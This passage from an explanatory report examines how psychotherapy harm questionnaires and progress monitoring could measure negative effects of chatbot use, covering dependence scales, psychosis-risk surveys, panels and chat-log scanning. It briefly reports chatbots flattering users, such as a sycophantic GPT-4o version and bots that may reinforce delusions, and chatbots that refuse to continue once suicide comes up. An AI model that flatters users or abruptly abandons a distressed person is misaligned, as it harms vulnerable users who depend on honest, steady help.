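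The researchers tried the items on 653 people in Sweden. Of these, 189 had just taken a smartphone self-help course for social anxiety. The other 464 had been in therapy within the past two years and were responding to a newspaper article or a radio programme about its negative effects. The researchers ran a factor analysis on only the events that people blamed on treatment, to find groups of items that tended to go together in people's answers. They kept 32 items in six groups.

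| Factor | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 10 | "I felt more worried" |
| Quality | 11 | "I did not have confidence in my therapist" |
| Dependency | 2 | "I think that I have developed a dependency on my therapist" |
| Stigma | 2 | "I became afraid that other people would find out about my treatment" |
| Hopelessness | 4 | "I stopped thinking help was possible" |
| Failure | 3 | "I lost faith in myself" |

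The six factors accounted for 58 percent of the variation in answers. The weakest factor, failure, fell well below one common statistical cut-off, and the researchers kept it mainly because it made theoretical sense. They dropped four items about internet treatment, including one about a poor user interface, because answers to them were barely related to answers on the other items, though they point out that an item that fails this test can still matter to patients.

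More than a third of the sample reported unpleasant memories, more stress or more anxiety. These figures are a poor guide to therapy patients in general, since 71 percent of the sample had come forward after publicity about harm. The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. Poor treatment had the highest average rating, 2.81, and suicidal thoughts had the lowest, 1.11, although 15 percent of people reported having them.

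Three other instruments cover things the NEQ leaves out. The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) has 21 items, and patients also use it to separate the effects of therapy from those of other circumstances. It includes malpractice, such as a physical attack by the therapist, which the NEQ omits. The Experiences of Therapy Questionnaire has 63 items and covers good experiences as well as bad ones. With Linden's checklist, therapists rate how severe each unwanted event was and, on a five-point scale, how closely it was related to the treatment, so it can't be used for a person who uses a chatbot without a therapist.

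Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* (Dietrichkeit, Hagemann-Goebel and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that used the INEP. The share of people reporting at least one negative effect was 15.2 percent among outpatients in one study and 93.8 percent among former patients recruited online in another.

### One in 20 patients, or more than half

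Crawford, Thana and colleagues (2016), in *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment*, surveyed people receiving treatment for anxiety or depression from 184 state-funded services in England and Wales. In earlier interviews, patients had distinguished brief upsets during therapy from longer-lasting harm, and some had found "negative" too mild a word. The survey therefore used a single question that asked whether people had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment". Of 14,587 respondents, 763 (5.2 percent) agreed strongly or slightly, and another 1,099 were unsure.

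The researchers sent out 76,950 questionnaires, and only 19.6 percent came back. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely as those who did to have had lasting bad effects, the true rate would be about 3 percent, and if they were twice as likely, nearly 10 percent. Many respondents were also still in treatment, so they could not know how long the effects would last. McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021), in *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, later surveyed people whose treatment had ended, which is a better time to ask.

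Twelve percent of Asian respondents and 10 percent of Black respondents reported lasting bad effects, compared with 5 percent of white respondents. The rate was also higher among people who did not feel they had received enough information beforehand (8 percent, against 5 percent of those who did). Crawford and colleagues suggest that well-informed patients may have had more realistic expectations. But patients may also decide after a bad experience that nobody warned them properly.

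*Negative effects of psychotherapy* (Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues, 2021) used a 20-item German version of the NEQ, which covers every factor except failure. The researchers screened 5,562 people from the general population rather than recruiting through publicity or clinics. They then interviewed 244 people, about half of those they had identified as being in therapy or having been in it within the past six years. Of the 244, 83.2 percent had experienced at least one of the 20 events, and 56.6 percent blamed therapy for at least one.

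That is more than ten times the British figure, but the two results don't conflict. A patient whose therapy left her stressed for a week counts in the German figure but not in the British one, which covers only lasting bad effects. Asking about more problems also raises the share of patients who report at least one. If 4 percent of patients blamed therapy for each of 20 unrelated problems, 56 percent would blame it for at least one. A chatbot company could therefore report a low or a high rate of negative effects from the same users by choosing between a single question and a long list.

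### Comparing answers from two groups

Dietrichkeit and colleagues gave the NEQ to both groups in a randomised trial of 84 outpatients with depression. One group had metacognitive training, a group course that teaches people to notice habits of thought such as jumping to conclusions. The other did cognitive remediation, which consisted of computer exercises for memory and concentration. Both groups had weekly sessions for eight weeks alongside their usual care. At the six-month follow-up, 74 people answered the questionnaire, although the item on sleep was missing because of a technical error. They could attribute each negative event to the study's training, another therapy or other circumstances.

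| | Metacognitive training (38 people) | Cognitive remediation (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events, any cause | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Blamed on the study's training | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Blamed on another therapy | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Blamed on other circumstances | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| People who blamed the training for at least one event | 13 (34%) | 19 (53%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Fewer people blamed the metacognitive training (34 percent) than the computer exercises (53 percent), but they listed about seven events each, compared with three or four among those who blamed the exercises. The trial was too small to establish whether this pattern is real. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in percentages runs from about 4 points higher for the training to 41 points higher for the exercises.

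As in the trials where everyone had a chatbot, similar scores can't show whether both treatments were harmless or equally harmful. Depressed people may also have many bad experiences over six months regardless of treatment.

Comparing groups is most informative when researchers count every event, whatever its supposed cause. Suppose 30 of 100 chatbot users and 30 of 100 people without a chatbot sleep badly, and 15 of the chatbot users blame the chatbot. Counting only the events blamed on the chatbot gives 15 against 0, although the chatbot has made no difference to how many people sleep badly. Now suppose 40 of the chatbot users and 30 of the others sleep badly, and nobody blames the chatbot. If the trial is large enough to rule out chance, the chatbot has caused ten more cases of bad sleep than it prevented, but counting only the events blamed on it gives 0 in both groups.

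### Can people tell what made them worse?

To answer the NEQ's third question, people must compare their lives with how their lives would have gone without the treatment, and they can be badly wrong. About two thirds of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study said the programme had helped them, although the randomised comparison pointed towards harm.

Memory is one source of error, since some of the people Strauss and colleagues interviewed were describing therapy from several years earlier. People who had finished therapy were more likely than current patients to say that it had left them worried or brought back unpleasant memories. These effects may become clear only with time, or people may reconstruct the past to explain how they feel now. With 20 items to compare, one or two differences could also arise by chance.

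Gratitude can keep people from reporting harm. In the same survey, people who rated their relationship with the therapist more highly attributed fewer negative effects to therapy (a correlation of −0.38). Therapy may do less harm when the relationship is good, or patients may be reluctant to blame someone they like. Chatbot users may be more candid because they have no therapist to offend, but the Replika users who felt guilty about leaving a companion idle might also hesitate to criticise it. Embarrassment could also lead to underreporting, since a user may not want to tell researchers that he stayed up until four in the morning talking to a chatbot girlfriend.

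Publicity probably biases answers the other way. Someone who has read about "AI psychosis" may blame her chatbot for an ordinary bad month, and expecting to feel worse may make her feel worse. Rozental and colleagues warn that a list of negative effects can suggest problems people would not otherwise have considered, and that asking repeatedly may draw attention to them. Researchers could reduce this problem by first asking people what has happened in their lives and only then mentioning chatbots.

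Questionnaires are least reliable when the harm affects judgement. A man who believes that a chatbot has revealed his special mission will not report this as a negative effect, though his relatives might. A woman with paranoid beliefs may say that the chatbot is controlling her when it isn't. Such errors can make the reported total too low or too high, so researchers can't correct for lost insight by adjusting it in one direction.

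People's explanations are more useful when they describe events that others can check. If someone writes "The chatbot told me to stop taking my tablets, and I did", researchers can look for the advice in the conversation and the missed tablets in pharmacy records, whereas "The chatbot made me depressed" is a guess about cause. Patients' complaints about therapy are often fairly specific. According to *Mostly harmless*, an article about treatment guidelines, patients often attribute adverse effects to the therapist's behaviour, problems in the relationship or a treatment that did not suit them.

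### When reported harm and symptom scores disagree

Researchers could use either measure if the people who report negative effects were nearly always the people whose symptoms got worse, but a study with only one measure will miss many people if the two groups barely overlap. For example, if 10 of 100 chatbot users reliably deteriorate, 30 blame the chatbot for at least one negative effect, and the two are unrelated, only about three people will be in both groups. The NEQ would then miss about seven of the ten who got worse, and a symptom scale would miss about 27 of the 30 who felt harmed.

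If symptom scores and patients' reports of harm showed low agreement, both measures could still be right. A patient can recover from depression and still be ashamed of having needed treatment. Another may deteriorate because she lost her job and correctly report no harm from therapy. But low agreement could also mean that people often fail to notice harm or blame it on the wrong thing.

In an indirect test by Strauss and colleagues, the number of negative effects that people blamed on therapy correlated at only −0.16 with their ratings of their progress, so one measure accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the other. But patients rated their own progress at the time of the interview, and a comparison with symptom scores from before and after therapy could give a different result. In their 2018 commentary, Rozental and colleagues were still unsure whether deterioration on the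 reliable change index corresponds to anything that patients experience as negative. Researchers studying chatbots could measure both reported negative effects and symptom deterioration, report how many people had one, both or neither, and interview some of those for whom the measures disagreed.

### What the chatbot questionnaires measure

Researchers have so far written more questionnaires about dependence on chatbots than about harm from them. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item scale tested on 526 people in Britain. Six items measure "instrumental dependency", or reliance on a chatbot for decisions and tasks ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"). The other six measure "relationship dependency", or treating the chatbot as a companion ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). People rate their agreement with each statement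 from 1 to 6.

The same paper describes two earlier scales. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items adapted from the criteria for gaming disorder, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, mostly about how much people use chatbots for information and tasks.

A single high score on any of these scales can't show that someone has deteriorated, because deterioration is a change. People can also depend on something that does them good, as someone with diabetes depends on insulin. On the LLM-D12, agreeing that the chatbot "helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" raises the dependency score. A lonely widow who finds comfort in a chatbot would therefore score higher because it helps her. Yankouskaya and colleagues accept that dependency need not mean dysfunction, and add that users may not see it as a problem even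 when it affects their independence or social lives.

Dependence is still a negative effect if the user doesn't want it. The scales don't measure whether users want it, but researchers could follow each item with the NEQ's second question, which is how badly the effect affected the person.

*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak link between dependence and symptoms among 200 students in Paraguay. Scores on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale had no significant association with depressive symptoms. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher on the dependence scale, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for background and course of study. The study measured depression with only two questions and was too small to detect a weak link reliably.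 The scale also has no clinical cut-off, so it can't be used to count how many of the students were dependent.

Researchers who read conversations also find far more signs of dependence than of harm. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversation histories that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They found behaviour suggesting emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, in 72 histories (63.2 percent) and visible harm in 12 (10.5 percent). At least 60 histories therefore showed signs of overreliance but no visible harm, though some of those users may have been harmed without telling the chatbot.

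### Psychosis risk and heavy use

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. After removing people who failed attention checks or left too many questions blank, the researchers analysed 952, of whom 846 had used generative AI. Respondents completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. The researchers classed 28 percent of the 952 as at elevated risk of psychosis. This is not a rate of illness, because a high score only makes it more likely that a clinician would find someone at risk.

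Among the AI users, 22 percent of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10 percent of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations a day (18 against 9.5 percent) and to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46.5 against 22 percent). The survey asked about the length of each session, and the share whose sessions usually lasted over 30 minutes did not differ significantly (13 against 10 percent), although the abstract lists use for more than 30 minutes a day as a difference between the groups.

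Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 items about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, 17 percent agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3 percent of the low-risk group. The most widely accepted item, that AI systems are at heart an attempt by powerful people to control the world, is also a political opinion, and 15 percent of the low-risk group agreed with it. As the researchers acknowledge, the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing, since people who hold suspicious ideas in general will probably have some about AI.

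The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether chatbots made anyone's unusual beliefs stronger. People with such beliefs may use chatbots more because they are lonely or because they want to discuss their ideas. Sensible replies may also have calmed some of them down.

### Adapting the NEQ for chatbot users

In *AI Psychotherapy*, a summary of the research, Ian Steenstra calls for validated instruments to measure the risks of AI therapy. The summary also mentions that some therapy questionnaires suit only the end of treatment. Chatbot use often has no end, so an adapted questionnaire would have to ask about a fixed period, such as the past month. The untested version below illustrates how the six factors might apply to chatbot use.

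| Factor | What would have to change | Possible item |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Very little | "I had more problems with my sleep" |
| Quality | Nearly every item | "The chatbot agreed with me when I needed another view" |
| Dependency | More items | "I kept talking to the chatbot after I wanted to stop" |
| Stigma | "Treatment" becomes "chatbot use"; add privacy | "I worried about who might read my conversations" |
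| Hopelessness | Very little | "I stopped thinking that anyone could help me" |
| Failure | Add decisions | "I trusted my own judgement less" |

The symptom items are the easiest to apply to chatbot use because they describe how a person feels, whatever the cause. One exception is the item on whether the problem that brought the patient to treatment got worse. Someone who used a chatbot for recipes had no such problem, so the item needs a "does not apply" option.

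The quality items cause the most difficulty. Several ask whether the treatment met the patient's expectations or produced results, but many chatbot users never had a goal. One item treats the lack of a closer relationship with the therapist as a negative effect, whereas critics of companion chatbots worry that the relationship becomes too close. Satisfaction may also be misleading, as it was when OpenAI's users seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The four internet items that the NEQ's developers dropped might be worth restoring, since a chatbot that forgets a painful conversation or suddenly changes its personality can upset people.

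Two items on dependency may be enough for therapy, which usually has a planned end and a therapist who can discuss dependency with the client. For chatbots, researchers would also want to know whether people lose sleep because of the conversations, try and fail to cut down, or turn to the chatbot before friends. Each item would keep the question about how badly the person was affected, so that contented users would not count as harmed.

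The NEQ omits some possible harms from chatbots. None of its 32 items covers seeing less of other people, so the widow who left her choir could truthfully answer no to all of them. The questionnaire also has no items about putting off seeing a doctor, acting on dangerous advice, or grieving when a company withdraws a chatbot.

A questionnaire can't detect strengthened delusions by asking people whether they have developed a false belief, because they think the belief is true. Buck and Maheux instead ask about the belief without calling it false, as in "I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI". Researchers could also ask whether friends or relatives have become worried about the person's ideas. But someone who is delighted with his discovery will rate its negative effect as zero, so he would count as unharmed in a total based on those ratings. Researchers should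 therefore report these items separately and follow them up with an interview.

The question about cause also needs more than two answers. The NEQ makes people choose between the treatment and other circumstances, yet in the British survey more patients were unsure than reported lasting bad effects. A questionnaire for chatbot users could let them choose between the chatbot, another treatment, something else, a combination and "don't know". People who choose the chatbot could then describe what it did.

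Before using such a questionnaire to estimate rates, researchers would need to test it on users who had not volunteered because of a news story. They would also need to give the same items, without the word "chatbot", to people who don't use chatbots. If non-users reported as much lost sleep and hopelessness as users, the users' answers would be weak evidence of harm, no matter how many of them blamed the chatbot.

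## Following people over time: progress monitoring, user panels and chat logs

A questionnaire that patients fill in after therapy comes too late to help anyone who got worse during it. Some clinics therefore measure symptoms at every session and warn the therapist when a patient is doing worse than expected. Researchers have also begun to follow chatbot users over time, but mostly through occasional surveys or the conversations themselves. There is seldom anyone who could step in when a user gets worse.

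### How progress monitoring works

The best-studied monitoring system uses the OQ-45, a questionnaire that the American psychologist Michael Lambert began developing in 1992. His *Presidential address* (2007) describes how it works.

1. Before each session, the patient spends about five minutes answering 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, work and satisfaction with life. A higher total means more distress, and a change of 14 points counts as reliable.
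2. Software compares the score with an expected recovery curve for people who started at a similar level. Lambert and two colleagues calculated these curves from the records of 11,492 patients, whom they sorted into 50 groups by starting score.
3. The therapist sees a coloured message. Green means that the patient is roughly on course, while yellow and red mark approximately the worst 15 and 10 percent for that stage of treatment.
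4. After a yellow or red alert, the therapist looks for the problem and changes the treatment if necessary. In the fuller version, the patient answers another 40 questions about the therapist, motivation, social support and recent events, and the therapist receives suggestions to match.

*Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes a student who kept asking her therapist's opinion of wedding dresses. The therapist thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alert, her answers to extra questions suggested that she lacked social support, and he realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that she had nobody else to ask. He suggested a joint session with her parents.

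Lambert estimates that the system flags about 88 percent of the patients who will finish worse, but that only about one alert in five is correct. If 80 of 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, therapists will receive roughly 350 alerts, of which 70 are correct. A clinic can tolerate the false alerts because a therapist can check an alert by asking the patient a few questions.

### What therapists miss

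In ordinary clinics, about 8 percent of patients reliably deteriorate and 56 percent show no reliable change, according to a review of more than 6,000 patients cited in *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*. The deterioration rate varies by setting and by therapist. Rozental and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which 6.9 percent of patients in psychiatric services deteriorated, compared with 1.8 percent in primary care. In Lambert's records, one therapist had seen more than 160 patients and 19 percent got worse, while another had seen more than 300 and fewer than 1 percent did. None of these figures has an untreated comparison group, so they don't show how much of the deterioration was due to therapy.

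Therapists seldom predict which clients will deteriorate. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) asked 40 therapists to predict which of their clients would finish treatment worse off. The therapists knew that about 8 percent probably would. Over three weeks they made predictions for 550 clients and named only three. Forty clients deteriorated, including one of the three, whom a trainee had named.

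The therapists were still right about 93 percent of the clients, because predicting that nobody will deteriorate is usually correct. They had also noticed that 16 of the clients were worse at a particular session than at the start, but did not expect the decline to last.

Reports differ on how many of the deteriorated clients the software identified in the same study. The original abstract gives 85 percent by the third session and 100 percent by the end of treatment. Lambert's 2007 address gives 77 percent for the three-week period, and his 2015 article gives 36 of the 40. The comparison also favoured the software, because its predictions and the measured outcomes were both based on the OQ-45, and the therapists couldn't see the scores. Even the lowest figure is far better than the therapists' one in 40, though the software also flagged many clients who didn't get worse.

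### Where the 23.2, 15.2 and 8.5 percent come from

Rozental and colleagues write that monitoring can reduce deterioration from 23.2 to 15.2 percent, and to 8.5 percent when therapists also get problem-solving tools. These rates are for patients who were doing worse in therapy than expected, and they come from two studies at an American university's counselling centre. Neither study randomly assigned clients to the groups being compared here.

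Rozental and colleagues take the first two figures from Lambert, Whipple and colleagues (2002), *Enhancing psychotherapy outcomes via providing feedback on client progress*. The semester in which a client sought help determined whether the therapist received feedback, so the groups may have differed in exam stress or other ways. At most 240 clients fell behind. Even if the analysis included all of them, in two equal groups, the 95 percent interval for the 8-point reduction would run from a reduction of about 18 points to an increase of about 2.

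The 8.5 percent figure comes from a 2003 study by Jason Whipple and colleagues. The therapists in that study chose which struggling clients would get the extra tools, and they may have picked those they thought most likely to respond. These were also different clients from those in the 2002 study, so the fall from 15.2 to 8.5 percent does not measure what the tools added.

*Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure* (Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, 2010) pooled the original records of 6,151 patients from six trials, including these two. The table covers only patients who fell behind.

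| What the therapist received | Worse, all patients | Worse, only patients who stayed long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 of 318 (20.1%) | No such restriction |
| Alerts | 58 of 427 (13.6%) | 24 of 263 (9.1%) |
| Alerts, with results also sent to the patient | 35 of 222 (15.8%) | 26 of 177 (14.7%) |
| Alerts and problem-solving tools | 47 of 415 (11.3%) | 12 of 217 (5.5%) |

Lambert's 2015 article reports the fall in deterioration as 20.1 to 5.5 percent. That compares every patient in the group without feedback with about half of those whose therapists had the tools. The patients in that half may have stayed in treatment because it was going well, so 11.3 percent is the fairer figure. Two of the three trials of the tools had no group without feedback, so the comparison is partly between patients in different trials. When the researchers compared the tools directly with alerts alone,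 the odds ratio for deterioration was 0.76, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.26, so it is unclear whether the tools prevented more deterioration than the alerts did.

The evidence for the alerts themselves is better, with an odds ratio for deterioration of 0.62 (0.40 to 0.98). Among patients who fall behind, alerts reduce the deterioration rate from 20.1 to 13.6 percent. If one patient in five falls behind, a clinic would have to monitor about 77 patients to prevent one from deteriorating. That may be worthwhile, since the questionnaire takes five minutes.

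Some of this benefit could come from how the researchers handled missing scores. When a patient stopped coming, they used her last score as her final one. A patient who left right after an alert was therefore recorded near her worst, even if she recovered the next month. In most of the trials, feedback kept struggling patients in treatment for two or three more sessions, which gave them more time to improve and more chances to be measured after a bad spell had passed.

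### Later trials

Lambert part-owns the company that sells the questionnaire, so trials by other teams are especially useful. Their results are more modest. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which feedback improved symptoms by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, and by 0.17 among patients who had fallen behind. Shimokawa and colleagues had found an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations from alerts alone among such patients. Effects were also smaller outside the United States.

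In some recent trials, feedback did not help inpatients with personality disorders or people with severe mood disorders, and may have harmed them. De Jong and colleagues also report evidence that alerts can be demoralising if they come without instructions for solving the problem. In one trial where alerts did help, therapists had been trained to work through obstacles with their supervisors.

De Jong and colleagues add that most trials use the same questionnaire both to give feedback and to judge the result. Patients who notice that their therapist is watching a score closely may start answering differently without feeling much better. Overall, monitoring probably prevents some deterioration in outpatients with milder problems, provided their therapists know what to do after an alert.

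### Does loneliness come before chatbot use or after it?

Researchers can't question ordinary chatbot users at each session, so they usually run a panel, in which the same people answer surveys months apart. To find out which change came first, they might predict each person's loneliness in September from both their loneliness and their chatbot use in May. If use in May improves the prediction, use came before the change. They can then test the reverse, whether loneliness in May improves a prediction of September use based on May use.

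Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tested whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. They followed a panel of 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months, surveying them every four months. Hedrih (2026) summarises the results in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent of participants used chatbots socially. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse.

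The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because only the first result appeared on both measures. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as breakups and moves, but smaller or slower changes could still explain the second result. For example, a man who starts working from home in April may use a chatbot more by May and feel cut off by September, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

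*Living with AI Companions*, the 2026 study of Character.AI users, has a weaker design for this question because it had only two surveys, about a year apart. How heavily people used chatbots at the first survey did not directly predict their wellbeing at the second. Heavy users at the first survey tended to be heavy users at the second, and heavier use at the second survey went with lower wellbeing and less time with other people. Because the researchers measured all three at the same time, the results fit equally well with chatbots displacing friends and with people using chatbots more because they had recently lost friends or become unhappy.

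The researchers adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier, which rules out the simplest explanation, that heavy users were unhappy all along. They also tried to correct for the 743 of 1,182 people who did not return, most of whom had left the website that recruited them. They estimated each person's chance of returning, partly from how many tasks the person had completed on the site, and included that estimate in the analysis. The correction works best if the number of completed tasks is unrelated to wellbeing, which is doubtful, since people who do many paid surveys may be short of money or spend more time at home.

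Average life satisfaction in this study fell from 4.99 at the first survey to 4.41 at the second. This fall may not reflect harm from a year of chatbot use. People with lower wellbeing were more likely to return, so some of the fall may come from who answered the second survey. The study also had no comparison group to show what happened to similar people over the same year.

The Aalto University study did have comparison groups. According to the university's announcement, the researchers analysed nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after each person first mentioned the chatbot. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more in these posts than in those of similar people who did not use Replika.

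This design accounts for people who were always gloomier than others, and for events that affected everyone on Reddit. It can't account for events in Replika users' own lives around the time they started using it. The study's interviews suggest that a loss or a breakup often leads people to a companion chatbot. If a woman's partner leaves in March and she first mentions Replika in April, her posts will probably be sadder over the following year with or without the chatbot. Matching her with someone whose earlier posts were similar won't help unless that person's partner also left. She may also have become more willing to write about her feelings, which a count of sad words would record as distress.

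### The Ash cohorts

Studies of Ash, a wellbeing chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI, come closer to progress monitoring because users answered questions more often. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, the 299-person pilot, participants completed symptom questionnaires every two weeks for six weeks, then at ten weeks, six months and a year. The researchers, several of whom work for Slingshot AI, used a statistical model to group people by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity changed over the first ten weeks. The model placed 57.2 percent in a "non-responding" group, 37.1 percent in an improving group and 5.7 percent in a rapidly improving one.

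Far fewer people got worse. At six weeks, 5 of 217 people (2.3 percent) had deteriorated on the depression scale and 4 (1.8 percent) on the anxiety scale. The 57.2 percent non-response rate is close to the 56 percent of patients in routine therapy who don't reliably change, but the two studies define non-response differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

The low deterioration rate is hard to attribute to Ash because the study had no comparison group. Everyone had at least moderate symptoms at the start, so regression to the mean would have lowered many scores anyway. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up, and 82 of the 299 are missing from the six-week count. If 10 percent of those 82 had got worse, the rate on the depression scale would be about 4 percent instead of 2.3. The researchers say their rate is lower than that of people on waiting lists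 in other studies, but those people entered under different conditions.

Among people who were improving, those who used Ash more tended to improve more. Ash may have helped them, or people who felt better may have been more inclined to keep using it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

In a larger study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) measured average changes in 1,284 new Ash users over four weeks. They report small improvements in life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and the number of days people left home. They included only people who answered both surveys, and these people used Ash heavily, for a median of about 39 hours over the four weeks. Users who disliked Ash and left would not appear in the results.

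The averages also hide many individual declines. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the reported test statistic implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, about one user in five scored at least two points lower after four weeks. Much of that is probably noise, since answers to a single question vary from day to day, and the paper doesn't report how many people declined.

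Van Swearingen and colleagues usefully checked for delusions of grandeur, which a flattering chatbot might encourage, by asking people whether they agreed that they had special abilities that others lack. The average answer did not change. However, if one user in a hundred had moved from the lowest answer to the highest, the average would have risen by only 0.03 points on the four-point scale, too little for the study to detect reliably.

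### What chat logs can measure

A company that stores conversations could monitor its users without questionnaires. Logs cover people who would never join a study, and software can scan them every day. But logs only record what people write, which can differ greatly from how they are doing. A scan for worrying messages would miss a woman who becomes too depressed to type, and it might flag dozens of messages from a novelist working on a book.

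In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the figures considerably.

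Suppose that one user in 1,000 writes about planning suicide, and the software detects 80 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The company would report a rate of 0.18 percent, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half the people it counted would have been flagged wrongly.

Even a perfect count would give only the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. The same 0.15 percent could appear whether ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, had made many of these people worse, or had helped people who had told nobody else.

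Changes in the figure would also be ambiguous. A warmer version of the chatbot might lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the count without any increase in suffering. A version that ended such conversations abruptly might teach people to avoid the subject, which would lower the count. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly total, because the 1.2 million people might be the same every week or largely different.

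Logs are better suited to finding individual conversations that need attention. In the Ash pilot, software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians agreed with every flag. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed crises and found none. By the rule of three, up to about 0.25 percent of the unflagged sessions, or about 18, could still have contained one. The software may have missed anywhere from none to about a fifth of the crises.

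### Trajectories instead of single replies

Counting alarming messages also doesn't show whether a person is getting worse or better. Suppose two users express the same moderately strong belief that strangers are following them. Three weeks ago, one was only uneasy and the other was certain. Software that looks only at today's message will treat them alike.

Morrin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about safety tests in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. Most tests grade a chatbot's final reply after one or a few exchanges, but conversations that go badly wrong can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. By then the user may have lost sleep and withdrawn from other people, even though no single reply looked dangerous. Morrin and colleagues want testers to grade every turn, record when warning signs first appear and whether the chatbot corrects itself, and check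 short tests against long, realistic conversations.

Companies have begun to run longer tests. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed steadier. Testing only the first reply would have missed most of that difference.

Morrin and colleagues accept that even grading every turn describes only the text, and point out that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They propose asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, and then finding out how they slept. They also want clinicians to report suspected cases, and patients to donate transcripts that researchers could link to hospital admissions and other health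 records.

This would be a real improvement, but it lacks the expected curve that progress monitoring depends on. Lambert's software can flag a patient as unusually far behind because it compares them with thousands of others who started at the same level, including those who recovered. Nobody has such curves for chatbot users. If researchers collect mainly the transcripts of people who ended up in hospital, they will find that intensity rose beforehand, but they won't know how often it rises just as steeply in people who come to no harm.

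### An alert with nobody to receive it

Even with good curves, somebody would have to act on the alerts. A therapist who gets a red message can check whether it is right, look for a cause, change the treatment or arrange more help. An unsupervised user has no treatment plan to change, and the company may not know her name or which country she is in.

The simplest option is to tell the user. In the trials that Shimokawa and colleagues pooled, sending results to both patients and therapists did not clearly reduce deterioration more than sending them to therapists alone. Those patients also had a therapist to discuss the results with. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports on an online trial that is closer to unsupervised use, in which one group received a message tailored to the individual. Six months later, 5.1 percent of that group had deteriorated, compared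 with 6.8 percent of people who were told nothing. The difference could easily be chance, so the trial gives little reason to think that such messages cause or prevent deterioration. It also tested only a single message, and repeated warnings might be more discouraging.

The chatbot could also change its own behaviour, for example by suggesting a break or a crisis line. Many chatbots refuse to continue once a conversation turns to suicide. Morrin and colleagues doubt that refusing is always safe, because patients whose therapy ends abruptly tend to do worse and callers to crisis lines often improve while someone stays with them. They acknowledge that this evidence comes from contact between people and doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm.

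A company could also employ people to review alerts. If 1.2 million users a week triggered one and each review took five minutes, the work would require about 2,500 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would spend much of their time on false alarms. If only 2 percent of users were going to deteriorate, instead of the 8 percent typical of therapy patients, and the system were otherwise as accurate as Lambert's, about one alert in 18 would be correct. Staff would then read the private conversations of 17 people who were not going to deteriorate for each one who was.

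This is the main privacy harm of monitoring, and it mostly affects people who are in no danger. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal affairs, crimes, illnesses and the secrets of relatives who never consented. Stored alerts could also end up with hackers, insurers or a court. Users who know that someone may read their chats may stop mentioning suicide, which would make the monitoring less accurate and could take away the only place where they talked about it.

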